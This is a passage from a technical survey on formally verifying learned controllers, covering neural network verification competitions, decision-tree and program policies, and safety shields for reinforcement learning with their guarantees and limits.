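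Today these checks are routine. VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run verification tools on the same questions, on hardware of equal cost. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The field is also growing. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part in 2025, on 25 sets of questions. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. Five of those sets give an idea of the range:

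| Network | Parameters | Average time limit | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 (see below) |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

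Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The best tool proved every property of VGG16, though some of these properties allow changes to only one pixel. No tool proved any property of the much smaller traffic-sign classifiers, and all 36 questions that were settled had counterexamples. The logic-formula networks exist because verification is hard in theory, but four tools settled all 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each.

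On the transformer set, one tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 questions, and the next best did so for 123. The set's designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so a wrong "proved" could easily go unnoticed. The organisers also counted ten of ACT's answers on other sets as incorrect, so 123 is probably the safer figure.

Neural network verifiers are complicated programs, and several in the competition made mistakes. The organisers counted 94 answers from fourth-placed NeuralSAT as incorrect, along with one from the winner, α,β-CROWN, and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck. A program that checks a decision tree leaf by leaf needs only a few dozen lines of code, which leaves much less room for such errors.

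Most of the image properties that the tools checked are local: the network must give the same label to a picture and to every picture that differs from it very slightly. Proving this for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't show that the network recognises stop signs. Even VGG16 is small next to a language model. The one Yu and colleagues tested with their gate has 26 billion parameters, almost 200 times as many.

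### VIPER: turning a network into a tree

Small trees are hard to train directly by reward, because a tiny change to one test can change the actions in a large region. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a neural network first and then fit a tree to its behaviour. Their algorithm, VIPER, needs two things from the network: the action it would choose in any state, and an estimate of the total future reward for each possible action. It works as follows:

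1. Run the network in the environment and record the states it reaches, together with the action it chooses in each.
2. Draw a training sample from these records, with more weight on states where a bad action would be costly. The weight is the difference between the estimated reward of the network's own action and that of the worst action.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.
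4. Run the tree in the environment, record the states *it* reaches, and look up what the network would have done there. Add these to the records and go back to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds (80 for the game Pong), keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 is necessary because the tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't, and so reaches states the network never visited. Without examples from those states, the tree wouldn't learn how to recover. Step 2 keeps the tree small. On an empty road it hardly matters whether the car steers a little to the left, so the tree shouldn't use leaves to copy that choice. On Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score. A version without the weights needed 7,967.

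Bastani and colleagues then checked how robust the Pong tree is by calculating how far the state can move before the tree's action changes. For each leaf with a different action, a program finds the distance from the state to the nearest point in that leaf's region. The smallest of these distances is the answer. This took under three seconds for each of five random states. For a neural network that plays the same game, Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

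That comparison is quite old, and today's verifiers would probably narrow the gap a lot. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* also points out that the two measurements come from very different software, so the times reflect the tools as well as the policies. The difference in how the work grows with size is stronger evidence than the measured times.

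#### A perfect score and a hidden mistake

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. VIPER produced a 31-node decision tree that scored the maximum in all 50 test games. They wanted to prove that the tree never misses the ball.

The researchers split the proof into repeating stretches of play. If the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it must return there within 40 steps without getting past the paddle. If this holds for every such starting position, it holds for every later stretch too. The ball moves in straight lines and the tree chooses among fixed paddle movements, so the claim can be written as a combination of linear inequalities. The researchers gave the negation of this claim to Z3, an SMT solver, so any solution it found would be a game that the tree loses.

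Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle misses it while swinging back and forth. The researchers used this counterexample to find the region where the decision tree chose badly, then added one test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action there. A second run proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. Each check took less than five seconds.

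The original network didn't lose from that starting position, but nobody could say whether it would lose from another. A mistake in the network would also have been harder to repair, because no single weight corresponds to one region of the screen.

The proofs for cart-pole, a task in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright, are weaker. A tree with one test and two actions got the maximum reward, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that it keeps the pole near upright, but the proof covers only ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also tried to prove that another tree would bring the pole to rest at the target position. Neither this tree nor the network it was trained from did so, despite perfect scores, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The researchers had to train a new tree from a different teacher to get a stable one.

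### Policies as short programs

A decision tree normally uses only the current state, while a program can also use earlier observations and do arithmetic with them. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The car has 29 sensors, and the program controls its steering and acceleration.

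The space of possible programs is far too large to search blindly, so a person first writes a *sketch*, which fixes the program's general form and leaves gaps to fill. The sketch for TORCS lets the program test sensor readings and use the results to choose one of several PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula that corrects an error according to its current size, its recent total and its rate of change. The search works roughly like VIPER. It trains a network, looks for a program that imitates it, runs the program, records what the network would have done in the situations that came up, and tries variations of the program until the reward stops improving. Without the sketch, the search reached its twelve-hour time limit before finding a program that could finish a lap.

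The resulting program for acceleration is three lines long. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise.

The programs were slower than the network, taking 61.6 seconds per lap instead of 54.3 on the easier track and 2 minutes 39 seconds instead of 1 minute 50 on the harder one. But they steered much more smoothly. They also finished every time on four tracks that neither had trained on, while the network always crashed. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the sketch, which rules out erratic policies that happen to do well on one track.

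They also proved two kinds of properties. First, if the engine speed has changed very little over the last six readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. Second, for normal sensor readings, the command always stays between −54.53 and 53.03. The researchers say the second result isn't very useful here because the simulator cuts off extreme commands anyway. Neither result guarantees that the car stays on the track. Readable code made the proofs possible, but proving the properties a passenger would care about also requires a description of the car and the road.

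### What a simpler policy costs in performance

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, compared networks with trees that imitate them on ten standard tasks. The trees had up to 1,024 leaves. These are the average rewards for six of the tasks:

| Task | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole | 488 | 500 |
| MountainCar: rock a car up a hill | −102 | −101 |
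| Swimmer: move a jointed swimmer forward | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander: land a spacecraft | 233 | 149 |
| HalfCheetah: run on two legs | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d: walk on two legs | 1,815 | 3,917 |

On simple tasks, the tree does about as well as the network. It did better on LunarLander, perhaps because the network had learned unhelpful behavior that the tree was too coarse to reproduce. But the running and walking tasks need smooth, coordinated commands to six joints, which a tree with fixed actions at its leaves can only approximate in steps.

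More leaves can help a tree match its network's reward. Bastani and colleagues report a 9,757-node tree for HalfCheetah that scored 4,014 points against its network's 4,189, or 96%, compared with 56% for the smaller tree in the table. But their network was much weaker than the one in the table, and the smaller tree scored more points, so the percentages depend as much on the networks as on the trees.

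Small trees can also be trained directly on reward, which may work better than imitation. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) does this with a method called DTPO, which starts with a single leaf that chooses actions at random. It runs the current tree for 10,000 steps, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and fits a new tree that makes those actions more likely. With at most 16 leaves, either DTPO or the imitation method VIPER beat the neural networks in 4 of 17 environments. Results varied a lot between tasks. On CartPole, DTPO averaged 494 and VIPER 367, but on a version of Pendulum, where the best possible score is zero, DTPO got −628, VIPER −207 and the better network −149.

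*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* makes the largest comparison, covering about 40,000 policies. They include linear formulas, trees, oblique trees (whose tests combine several inputs) and very small networks, all trained to imitate larger networks. No type was best on every task. Small networks tended to do best on the classic control tasks and trees on Atari games. The best compromise between simplicity and reward was a tree on Pong and a small network on LunarLander. None of the small policies scored high enough to count as solving Seaquest, a game whose state has 180 numbers.

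The study timed random formal queries only on the networks, because trees would have needed different software. Each query tested whether a state in one range could lead to an action in another, and the time needed to rule this out fell steeply as the networks got smaller. A smaller network is therefore another way to make a policy easier to verify, and on some tasks it may reduce reward less than a tree would.

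A large tree can sometimes be made smaller after it is built. On a version of LunarLander, Ringer and Tokic reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32. Its average reward fell from 237 to 206, which still counts as solving the task, though the reward varied so much between runs that the exact loss is uncertain. The reduction mainly helps people who want to read the tree, since a verifier can easily handle 1,024 leaves.

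### Where the advantage shrinks

Practitioners often add up the outputs of many trees, because these *ensembles* predict better than single trees. Ensembles lose most of the single tree's advantage in verification. For the clause "a or b or not c", a tree with four leaves can output 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. Given a formula that joins such clauses with "and", an ensemble with one tree per clause can output the number of clauses exactly when some input satisfies the formula. Verifying ensembles is therefore as hard in the worst case as verifying ReLU networks, even when every tree is tiny. Some questions are hard even for a single tree. Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the smallest set of input values that guarantees a tree's decision is NP-complete.

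For any policy, behaviour over time is harder to verify than single decisions. The braking tree meets its requirement, but at 8 m from a wall and 14 m/s, leaf D makes the car accelerate. If the brakes slow the car by 8 m/s every second, it needs 14² / (2 × 8) = 12.25 m to stop, so it will hit the wall even though it obeys the 5 m rule. To prove that the car never crashes, a verifier needs an environment model, which describes how distance and speed change after each action. This is why Bastani and colleagues could prove that the tree never loses the simplified Pong, whose physics they knew, but could only check robustness for the Atari version.

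The number of cases also multiplies with each time step. The tree for simplified Pong has 16 leaves, so there are 16⁴⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) conceivable sequences of leaves over 40 steps. Z3 can rule out most of them without checking each one, much as network verifiers do with on-off patterns. Verifying a tree over many steps therefore becomes more like verifying a network.

Some networks do pass such checks. In VNN-COMP 2026, two tools settled all 80 questions about the stability of a neural-network controller for a simulated drone, with a second small network approximating the physics. Three tools settled all 12 questions in another set, about whether networks that certify a controller as safe are right in *every* state within given limits, instead of only near some example. The systems had two to six state variables.

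Decision trees are most seriously limited on images and text, because they need meaningful quantities to test and the brightness of a single pixel isn't one. All the successful policies described here avoid this problem by using inputs that are already meaningful. VIPER's Pong tree gets the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle from software that extracts them from the picture, the racing programs read sensors, and the 2025 comparison used versions of the Atari games that supply lists of objects. If a neural network has to find the obstacle in a camera image, the proof about the braking tree covers only what happens after the network has output a distance, so the car will still accelerate if the network outputs 20 m when the obstacle is 4 m away.

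Verifying language classifiers has the same difficulty. For the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP, a large network first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools verify only the small classifier that follows. They check whether it gives the same answer for every point in the smallest box containing a sentence and several rewordings of it. A new rewording can fall outside that box, where the proof doesn't apply.

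### A small gate instead of a new policy

Replacing the network makes sense where a small tree performs just as well, as on CartPole or MountainCar. For harder tasks, a replacement policy would have to express everything the network can do, so engineers often prefer to keep the network and add a gate that expresses only the requirement.

For the car, a rule with two leaves is enough: if the obstacle is nearer than 5 m, replace the proposed action with "brake", and otherwise let it through. The proof takes one line, because the network's action passes through only at 5 m or more. It holds whether the network has 300 units or 26 billion parameters, and whether or not its input is a camera image, as long as the gate gets a reliable distance from any source. The gate also leaves the network's actions unchanged at longer distances, whereas the HalfCheetah tree earned 44% less reward than its network.

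The gate's proof also survives retraining, whereas a proof about one set of network weights says nothing about the next.

This gate still wouldn't prevent a crash at 14 m/s, because the car can't stop in time once the obstacle is within 5 m. A better rule must brake earlier at higher speeds. With these brakes, a car moving at v m/s needs v²/16 metres to stop, plus the distance it travels before they act. It needs more on a wet road, and the obstacle may be moving. As these complications add up, it soon becomes safer to have a program compute the thresholds from an environment model than to have an engineer guess them.

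## Shields computed from a model of the environment

Many systems, like the car that couldn't stop within 5 m, need a gate that intervenes early. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, where the car has to slow down long before anything abnormal happens.

Before deployment, a program uses the environment model to look ahead and work out which actions the shield should block in each state, so that the shield intervenes at the right time.

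### The safety game

Könighofer and colleagues explain the computation with a delivery drone on a grid. In a small version of their example, a building fills column 5 from row A to row D. At each step the drone flies one cell north or one cell east, but a southwest wind may push it one cell northeast instead. The environment model contains no probabilities, so the wind may blow at every step, at some steps or never.

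The program treats this as a game in which the drone picks a direction and the environment then picks the outcome. It solves the game backwards from the crash:

1. Mark the cells of the building as unsafe.
2. Mark every other cell where both directions have at least one possible outcome in a marked cell.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. In each unmarked cell, allow only the directions whose outcomes are all unmarked.

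The first round marks 4A, 4B and 4C. From 4A, for example, flying east hits the building, and flying north can end in 5B if the wind blows. The cell 4D stays unmarked because flying north from there leads to 4E or 5E, and both are clear. The second round marks 3A and 3B, the third marks 2A, and the fourth finds nothing. The numbers in this table give the round in which the program marks each cell:

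| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| D | safe | safe | safe | safe | building |
| C | safe | safe | safe | 1 | building |
| B | safe | safe | 2 | 1 | building |
| A | safe | 3 | 2 | 1 | building |

The shield therefore blocks "east" at 1A, although the building is four cells away. The drone could end up in 2A, and from there three gusts in a row would carry it through 3B and 4C into the building at 5D.

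Every unmarked cell has at least one direction with only unmarked outcomes, because otherwise step 2 would have marked it. So a drone that starts in an unmarked cell and takes only allowed directions always has one available and never reaches a marked cell.

When rules depend on the past, the program must also combine their state machine with the environment model. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. Each of the game's 602 states therefore records both the water level and how recently the valve changed. The resulting shield doesn't let the valve open above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. When the level gets low,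 the shield opens the valve until the tank holds 4 litres. The program computed both limits from the rules and the environment model.

The environment model can be rough as long as it includes everything that might happen. The tank's model gives only ranges for the flow and leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The learned model has to learn that relationship, but the shield doesn't need it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out the temperature and the drone's destination for the same reason, which can make the environment model much smaller.

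A shield can also keep some goals reachable, for example by blocking flights that would leave a drone without enough battery to reach its destination, but it can't make the drone go there.

A program can't go through a robot's states one by one when positions and speeds are continuous, and a shield may reach a state in which no action satisfies all its rules. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that is proven before deployment never to reach such a state. While the robot runs, the shield replaces a forbidden action with the closest acceptable one. In the paper's navigation task, a robot without a shield reached its target in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. The paper reports that the shield made the robot safe without lowering its success rate. However, the proof assumes that the robot's movements are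 known and predictable.

It also doesn't detect a badly written rule. In an introductory example that Kim and colleagues call highly simplified, a robot on a line must never go below position 0, and the rule forbids steps below −1 when the position is under 1. A robot at 0.5 could still take a step of −0.8 and end up at −0.3. A rule can therefore be wrong even if it always leaves an allowed action.

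### Filtering choices or overwriting them

A *pre-shield* gives the learned model a list of allowed actions to choose from. A *post-shield* checks the model's choice and replaces it if it isn't allowed. Both can block the same actions, but they affect training differently.

With a pre-shield, the learned model makes the final decision, choosing the action it scores highest from a list of allowed actions. The training algorithm has to accept such a list. Several common algorithms have versions that do, but others are hard to adapt. A post-shield works with any training algorithm and can even be added to a policy that has already been trained.

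A post-shield can replace a disallowed action with the allowed action most similar to it. Alternatively, the learned model can rank actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked one that is allowed.

Deciding which action to credit with a reward is more awkward. Suppose the drone at 1A proposes "east", the shield sends it north, and it earns a reward. If the training algorithm credits the reward to "east", the drone may keep proposing "east", which is harmless only while the shield is running. The algorithm could punish "east" instead, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out.

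Some training algorithms provably find the best policy if they train for long enough. They keep that guarantee with a shield, provided the shield's corrections don't change over time, because a fixed shield acts as part of the environment.

### Early experiments and current scale

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on small tasks:

| Task | Requirement | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
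| Robot on a 9×9 grid | Never crash, and never stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds | No penalties, and mostly faster learning |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Never crash | 0.6 seconds | No penalties, and the best path with one version of the shield |
| Simulated car driving round a block | Never hit a wall | 2 seconds | No crashes, while the car without a shield still crashed at the end of training |
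| Seaquest, a submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, and don't surface early without divers | Not given | No violations, and about the same score |
| Water tank | The rules above | Under 1 second | The best policy, sooner than without a shield |

On the 15×9 grid, the robot found the best path only when it submitted a ranking of three actions and got no punishment for those the shield rejected. On the 9×9 grid, a robot trained with large penalties for unsafe actions instead of a shield never reached the highest reward.

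In all these tasks the environment was a program, so the researchers could know it very well. In Seaquest, the learned model received only the picture on the screen, but the shield received the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator, whereas a real submarine would have to measure them.

Könighofer and colleagues later repeated the comparison with two drones. In the environment model, one drone tries to hit the other. The shielded learner never collided, even during training, and learned to deliver packages much faster than the unshielded learner, which eventually did about as well after many collisions.

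Shields can also slow learning down. A learner that never visits unsafe states may generalise worse, and a strict shield may keep it away from the best route.

Könighofer and colleagues write that current methods can handle environments with billions of states. About 30 yes-no variables are enough to produce a billion states, and real applications may need far more.

Writing the environment model also takes work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model from the code of simulated grid worlds with a single command, so the user doesn't have to write or look at it. This is convenient for research in simulation, where the code defines the environment, but there is no such code for a real street.

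### Risk that cannot be zero

The safety game treats every possible event as if it will happen, which can make a shield very cautious. Suppose the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone at each step. A drone that starts at 2A and keeps flying north crashes only if three gusts come in a row, because a single calm step takes it to an unmarked cell. The probability of three gusts in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, but the game still marks 2A as dangerous.

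A delivery company might accept that risk, and in many environments it has to accept some risk. If any sensor can fail at any moment, every action may be unsafe in the worst case, and then no shield can give an absolute guarantee of safety.

The alternative is to add probabilities by modelling the environment as a *Markov decision process*, which lists the probability of each next state for every state and action. The requirement then limits the probability of disaster, usually within a fixed number of steps, because even a tiny risk at each step adds up to near certainty if there is no time limit.

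A program again works backwards to compute the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from each state. For the drone at 4C, the best action is to fly north, with a risk of 5%. North is also best at 4B, where the risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%, because the drone may crash at once or get to 4C and crash there. At 4A the lowest risk is about 14.3%.

In another demonstration, Könighofer and colleagues used a wind of this strength and limits of 0%, 3% and 5% over 20 steps. With the 0% limit, the drone flew all the way round the buildings. With the 3% and 5% limits, it flew between them but stayed slightly farther from them than a drone without a shield. It also learned faster and received more reward with these two limits than with the 0% limit or no shield.

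#### Judging one step at a time

A shield can keep the risk within the limit at every step and still let the total risk exceed it. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps. At each step the agent can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which leads to disaster with a probability of 0.1. The limit for all four steps together is also 0.1, so an agent that doesn't choose at random may take B at most once.

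Suppose a shield allows an action if the agent could still stay within the limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. At the first step, B followed by three As carries a risk of exactly 0.1, so the shield allows B. If the agent survives, the same calculation applies at the next step, so the shield allows B all four times. If the agent takes B each time, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, more than three times the limit. With twenty steps it would be about 0.88.

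The shield could record that the agent has already taken B and block it from then on. This solves the problem in the chain, but Könighofer and colleagues find that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict an agent for past risks even when those risks led to no harm. The shield could also block B altogether, but in other environments this can leave no allowed action. Könighofer and colleagues choose the first option and accept that it doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the limit.

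### No shield is both safe and fully permissive

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that some environments have no shield that is both safe and maximally permissive. A shield is safe if every agent stays within the risk limit once the shield has corrected it, and maximally permissive if it never interferes with an agent that would have stayed within the limit anyway. When the limit is zero, the ordinary shield from the safety game is both, but for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with five states in which no shield is both.

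The proof is short. Take a limit of 0.5 and a drone that the wind blows left or right with equal probability. On each side there is a safe route and a route that always ends in a crash. Consider three agents:

- The first takes the crash route on the left and the safe route on the right. Its risk is 0.5, which is acceptable.
- The second does the opposite, so its risk is also 0.5.
- The third takes the crash route on both sides. Its risk is 1.

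Suppose the drone is on the left and the agent proposes the crash route. The shield can't tell whether this is the first agent or the third, because they have behaved identically so far. If it blocks the action, it interferes with the first agent, even though that agent is acceptable. If it allows the action, it has to stop the third agent when the drone is on the right. But there the third agent looks just like the second, so the shield interferes with the second agent, even though that agent is also acceptable.

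As with secrecy, the requirement concerns all possible runs, while a shield observes only one. A shield can still be safe if it blocks some acceptable behaviour, but how much it blocks matters in practice.

#### What Heck and colleagues offer instead

Their *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that didn't arise. It never interferes with an acceptable agent, but it lets some unacceptable ones through, including the third agent above. Their *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about those situations. It is safe, but in their tests it was no more permissive than a shield with a limit of zero.

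A *saturated* shield is a compromise: it is safe, but allowing any further agent would make it unsafe. In the example, one saturated shield could allow the crash route on the left and never on the right, while another could do the reverse. The safety requirement gives no reason to prefer either one.

Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they have no general algorithm for computing one, so they start from the zero-risk shield and add permissions one at a time. They keep a permission only if the worst agent the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The *offline* version takes candidate permissions from a log of the agent's behaviour. The *online* version collects them while the agent runs and updates the shield between runs.

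The shield must not change during a run. If it did, an agent could propose the crash route on whichever side it landed, and the shield would approve it because it had not yet permitted the crash route on the other side. The risk would be 1, even though each version of the shield is safe on its own.

The next table gives results for an agent that ignores safety, with a limit of 0.2. Each percentage is the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed, followed in brackets by the resulting probability of disaster. The "step-by-step" shield blocks an action only if that one action raises the lowest achievable risk by too much.

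| Environment | Risk without a shield | Zero-risk shield | Step-by-step shield | Online shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor (15 states) | 0.125 | 2.0% (0) | 73.5% (0.125) | 93.6% (0.125) | 96.8% (0.125) |
| Power management (797 states) | 0.479 | 77.1% (0) | 100% (0.479) | 87.0% (0.062) | 90.8% (0.097) |
| Drone delivery (1,859 states) | 0.240 | 20.7% (0) | 100% (0.240) | 53.8% (0.160) | 65.6% (0.200) |
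| Larger drone delivery (87,000 states) | 0.912 | 16.0% (0) | 91.5% (0.139) | 73.3% (0.197) | 74.3% (0.200) |

The step-by-step shield broke the limit in two of the four environments. In the largest environment, it kept to the limit and allowed more than either of the safe shields, but nothing guaranteed that. In the corridor, the agent was already within the limit, but the zero-risk shield still blocked 98% of its actions.

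The gains are smaller when the limit is stricter. With a limit of 0.05, the offline shield allowed only 25.9% of the actions in the smaller drone environment, and in the corridor it allowed no more than the zero-risk shield did.

Even the slowest shield makes more than 700 decisions a second, which is fast enough for many uses. But 87,000 states is far fewer than billions, and the method requires knowing every probability in the environment model exactly.

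#### Making the agent commit in advance

Another way to deal with the theorem is to get more information from the agent. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for environments with known probabilities, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to environments where they are unknown.

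The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the limit. With each action, it has to declare how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The shield checks that the average of these budgets, weighted by each state's probability, is no higher than the current budget. A budget can't be lower than the lowest risk achievable from its state.

In the example with two sides, all agents start with a budget of 0.5. The first agent assigns a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. The second does the reverse. The third would need 1 on both sides, so the shield stops it. The theorem still holds, because it covers shields that receive only the history and the proposed action. Here the agent must also commit to budgets for situations that may never arise.

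When computed exactly, this shield lets an agent earn as much reward as the best policy that stays within the limit. But the agent has to learn how to distribute its budget, so the method is better suited to training an agent with the shield than to making a finished policy safer.

### When the environment model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system can break its specification only after the environment does something the environment model rules out.

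If the environment departs from the model, their construction counts this as a win for the shield, which then allows every action from that point on. This makes sense in a proof, since the theorem doesn't cover environments that don't fit the model. In a real water tank it would be a bad default, because a burst pipe could switch off the protection just when somebody needs it. Könighofer and colleagues recommend defining a fallback for unexpected states, such as braking, landing or taking the safest available action. Aircraft designers often use a separate backup controller for this.

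An environment model that allows more behaviors is less likely to exclude something the real environment does, but the shield then blocks more actions. Alshiekh and colleagues show that their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far could turn that action into a violation, and a broader model leaves more such environments.

Allowing for some faults would make the tank's shield only slightly more restrictive. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second instead of 2, the shield would have to keep the valve closed above 90 litres instead of 93. But if a fault could let in 40 litres a second, three seconds would overfill even an empty tank. The valve could never open, so the tank would run dry and no shield could meet the specification. Engineers have to decide which faults to include, because the proof doesn't determine this.

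The shield also needs the correct current state. If the drone's position estimate is off by one cell, the shield may apply the rules for 1B when the drone is in 1A and allow "east". Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Researchers have computed cautious shields for environments the agent can only partly observe, but finding the best policy in such environments can be undecidable.

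#### Repairing the rules while the system runs

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong assumption. A pump in a mine has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The environment model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the shield's behaviour is undefined.

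When their system detects such an event, it pauses the agent and looks for a weaker assumption that fits what happened. It then checks whether a shield could still meet all the requirements under this assumption. If so, it computes the new shield and continues. If not, it weakens the requirements as well.

In the mine, the program has to weaken the rules, because no pump setting satisfies both when there is methane and high water. The mine's operators would probably rather choose between a flood and a possible explosion themselves, and do so earlier. The program does at least give a readable statement of what it has changed. Georgescu and colleagues report perfect compliance in simulations of the mine and of Seaquest, but compliance means less once the program has weakened a rule.

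### Learning the environment model from data

People often know roughly what can happen but not how likely it is. They could estimate the probabilities from data and compute a shield from the estimates. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this approach on simulated tasks such as Pac-Man, and the shield often broke the risk limit when the samples were small or moderate. For example, if no crash occurred in the sample, the shield is computed as if crashes were impossible.

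The robust shield takes an interval for each probability and uses the worst value in it. Suppose a drone has flown north from some cell 1,000 times without a crash. A 95% confidence interval for the probability of a crash runs from 0 to about 0.37%. For 95% confidence that 1,000 such intervals all contain the true values, each interval must be wider, and this one would run to about 1.1%. If all the intervals do contain the true values, the shield provably keeps the agent within the limit.

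The robust shields are cautious when there is little data. In one version of Pac-Man, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With up to 20,000 samples for each state and action, the agents earned nearly as much as with exact probabilities. The robust shields also met the limit in the tests, but each test used only 15 runs, so the proof is much better evidence than the measurements.

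The proof relies on samples from a simulator in which the researchers can try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so the guarantee is only as good as that simulator. No amount of data can prove that an unobserved event is impossible, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that they know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a certain known probability. A rare accident that nobody thought of violates the first assumption and may well violate the second.

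#### Learning during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the possible transitions are known and estimate their probabilities while the agent trains, so they don't need such a simulator. Every 1,000 training runs, the program computes a new shield from the data collected so far.

A cautious shield blocks actions it has little data about, so the agent never tries them and the data never improve. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a random action in 5% of its steps, even if the shield would block it. This helps the agent learn but leaves part of the training unshielded.

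In one environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. Without a shield, the final policy crashed in 99.2% of runs. With the learned shield, it crashed in about 4%, similar to the 4.5% for a shield computed from the true probabilities, but its average reward was much lower, at 8.3 against 19.9. In a simulated aircraft encounter, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of runs, although the shield's limit was 5%. The other aircraft moved at random, so the estimates stayed imprecise, and the shield often had to fall back on the least risky action available. Like the shield in the chain example, it also assesses each step without counting past risks.

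How far the shield looked ahead made a large difference. In an environment with two long roads, the risky road led to disaster in 40.1% of runs. A shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead let the agent take that road every time, the same result as with no shield, while one that looked 100 steps ahead prevented every disaster. Near the gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut crashes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2. With the 200-step lookahead, the agent avoided crashes mostly because it did hardly anything useful.

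#### Shields without an environment model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does not use a model of the environment. A neural network estimates the minimum amount of unsafe behaviour that could follow each action, and the shield uses these estimates to keep the agent within a set limit. On six simulated robot tasks, the method occasionally exceeded its limits by small amounts, while most competing methods exceeded them more often.

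A proof also shows that the expected cost exceeds the budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the network's largest error in any situation and γ is a number slightly below 1 that determines how much later costs count. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.05 allows an excess of 10, which is as large as the entire cost limit in four of the six tasks. Calculating the bound also requires knowing the network's largest error over all situations, so the theorem, though correct, can't be used before deployment to determine how safe the robot will be.

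## Verified backup controllers and formal traffic rules in aircraft and cars

Computing a shield for an aircraft would mean solving a game over every combination of position, speed, heading and terrain. Aviation engineers usually pick one simple escape manoeuvre instead, such as levelling the wings and climbing, and let the pilot or the learned model do anything that leaves enough room for it. Car engineers do much the same with braking.

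### The Simplex architecture

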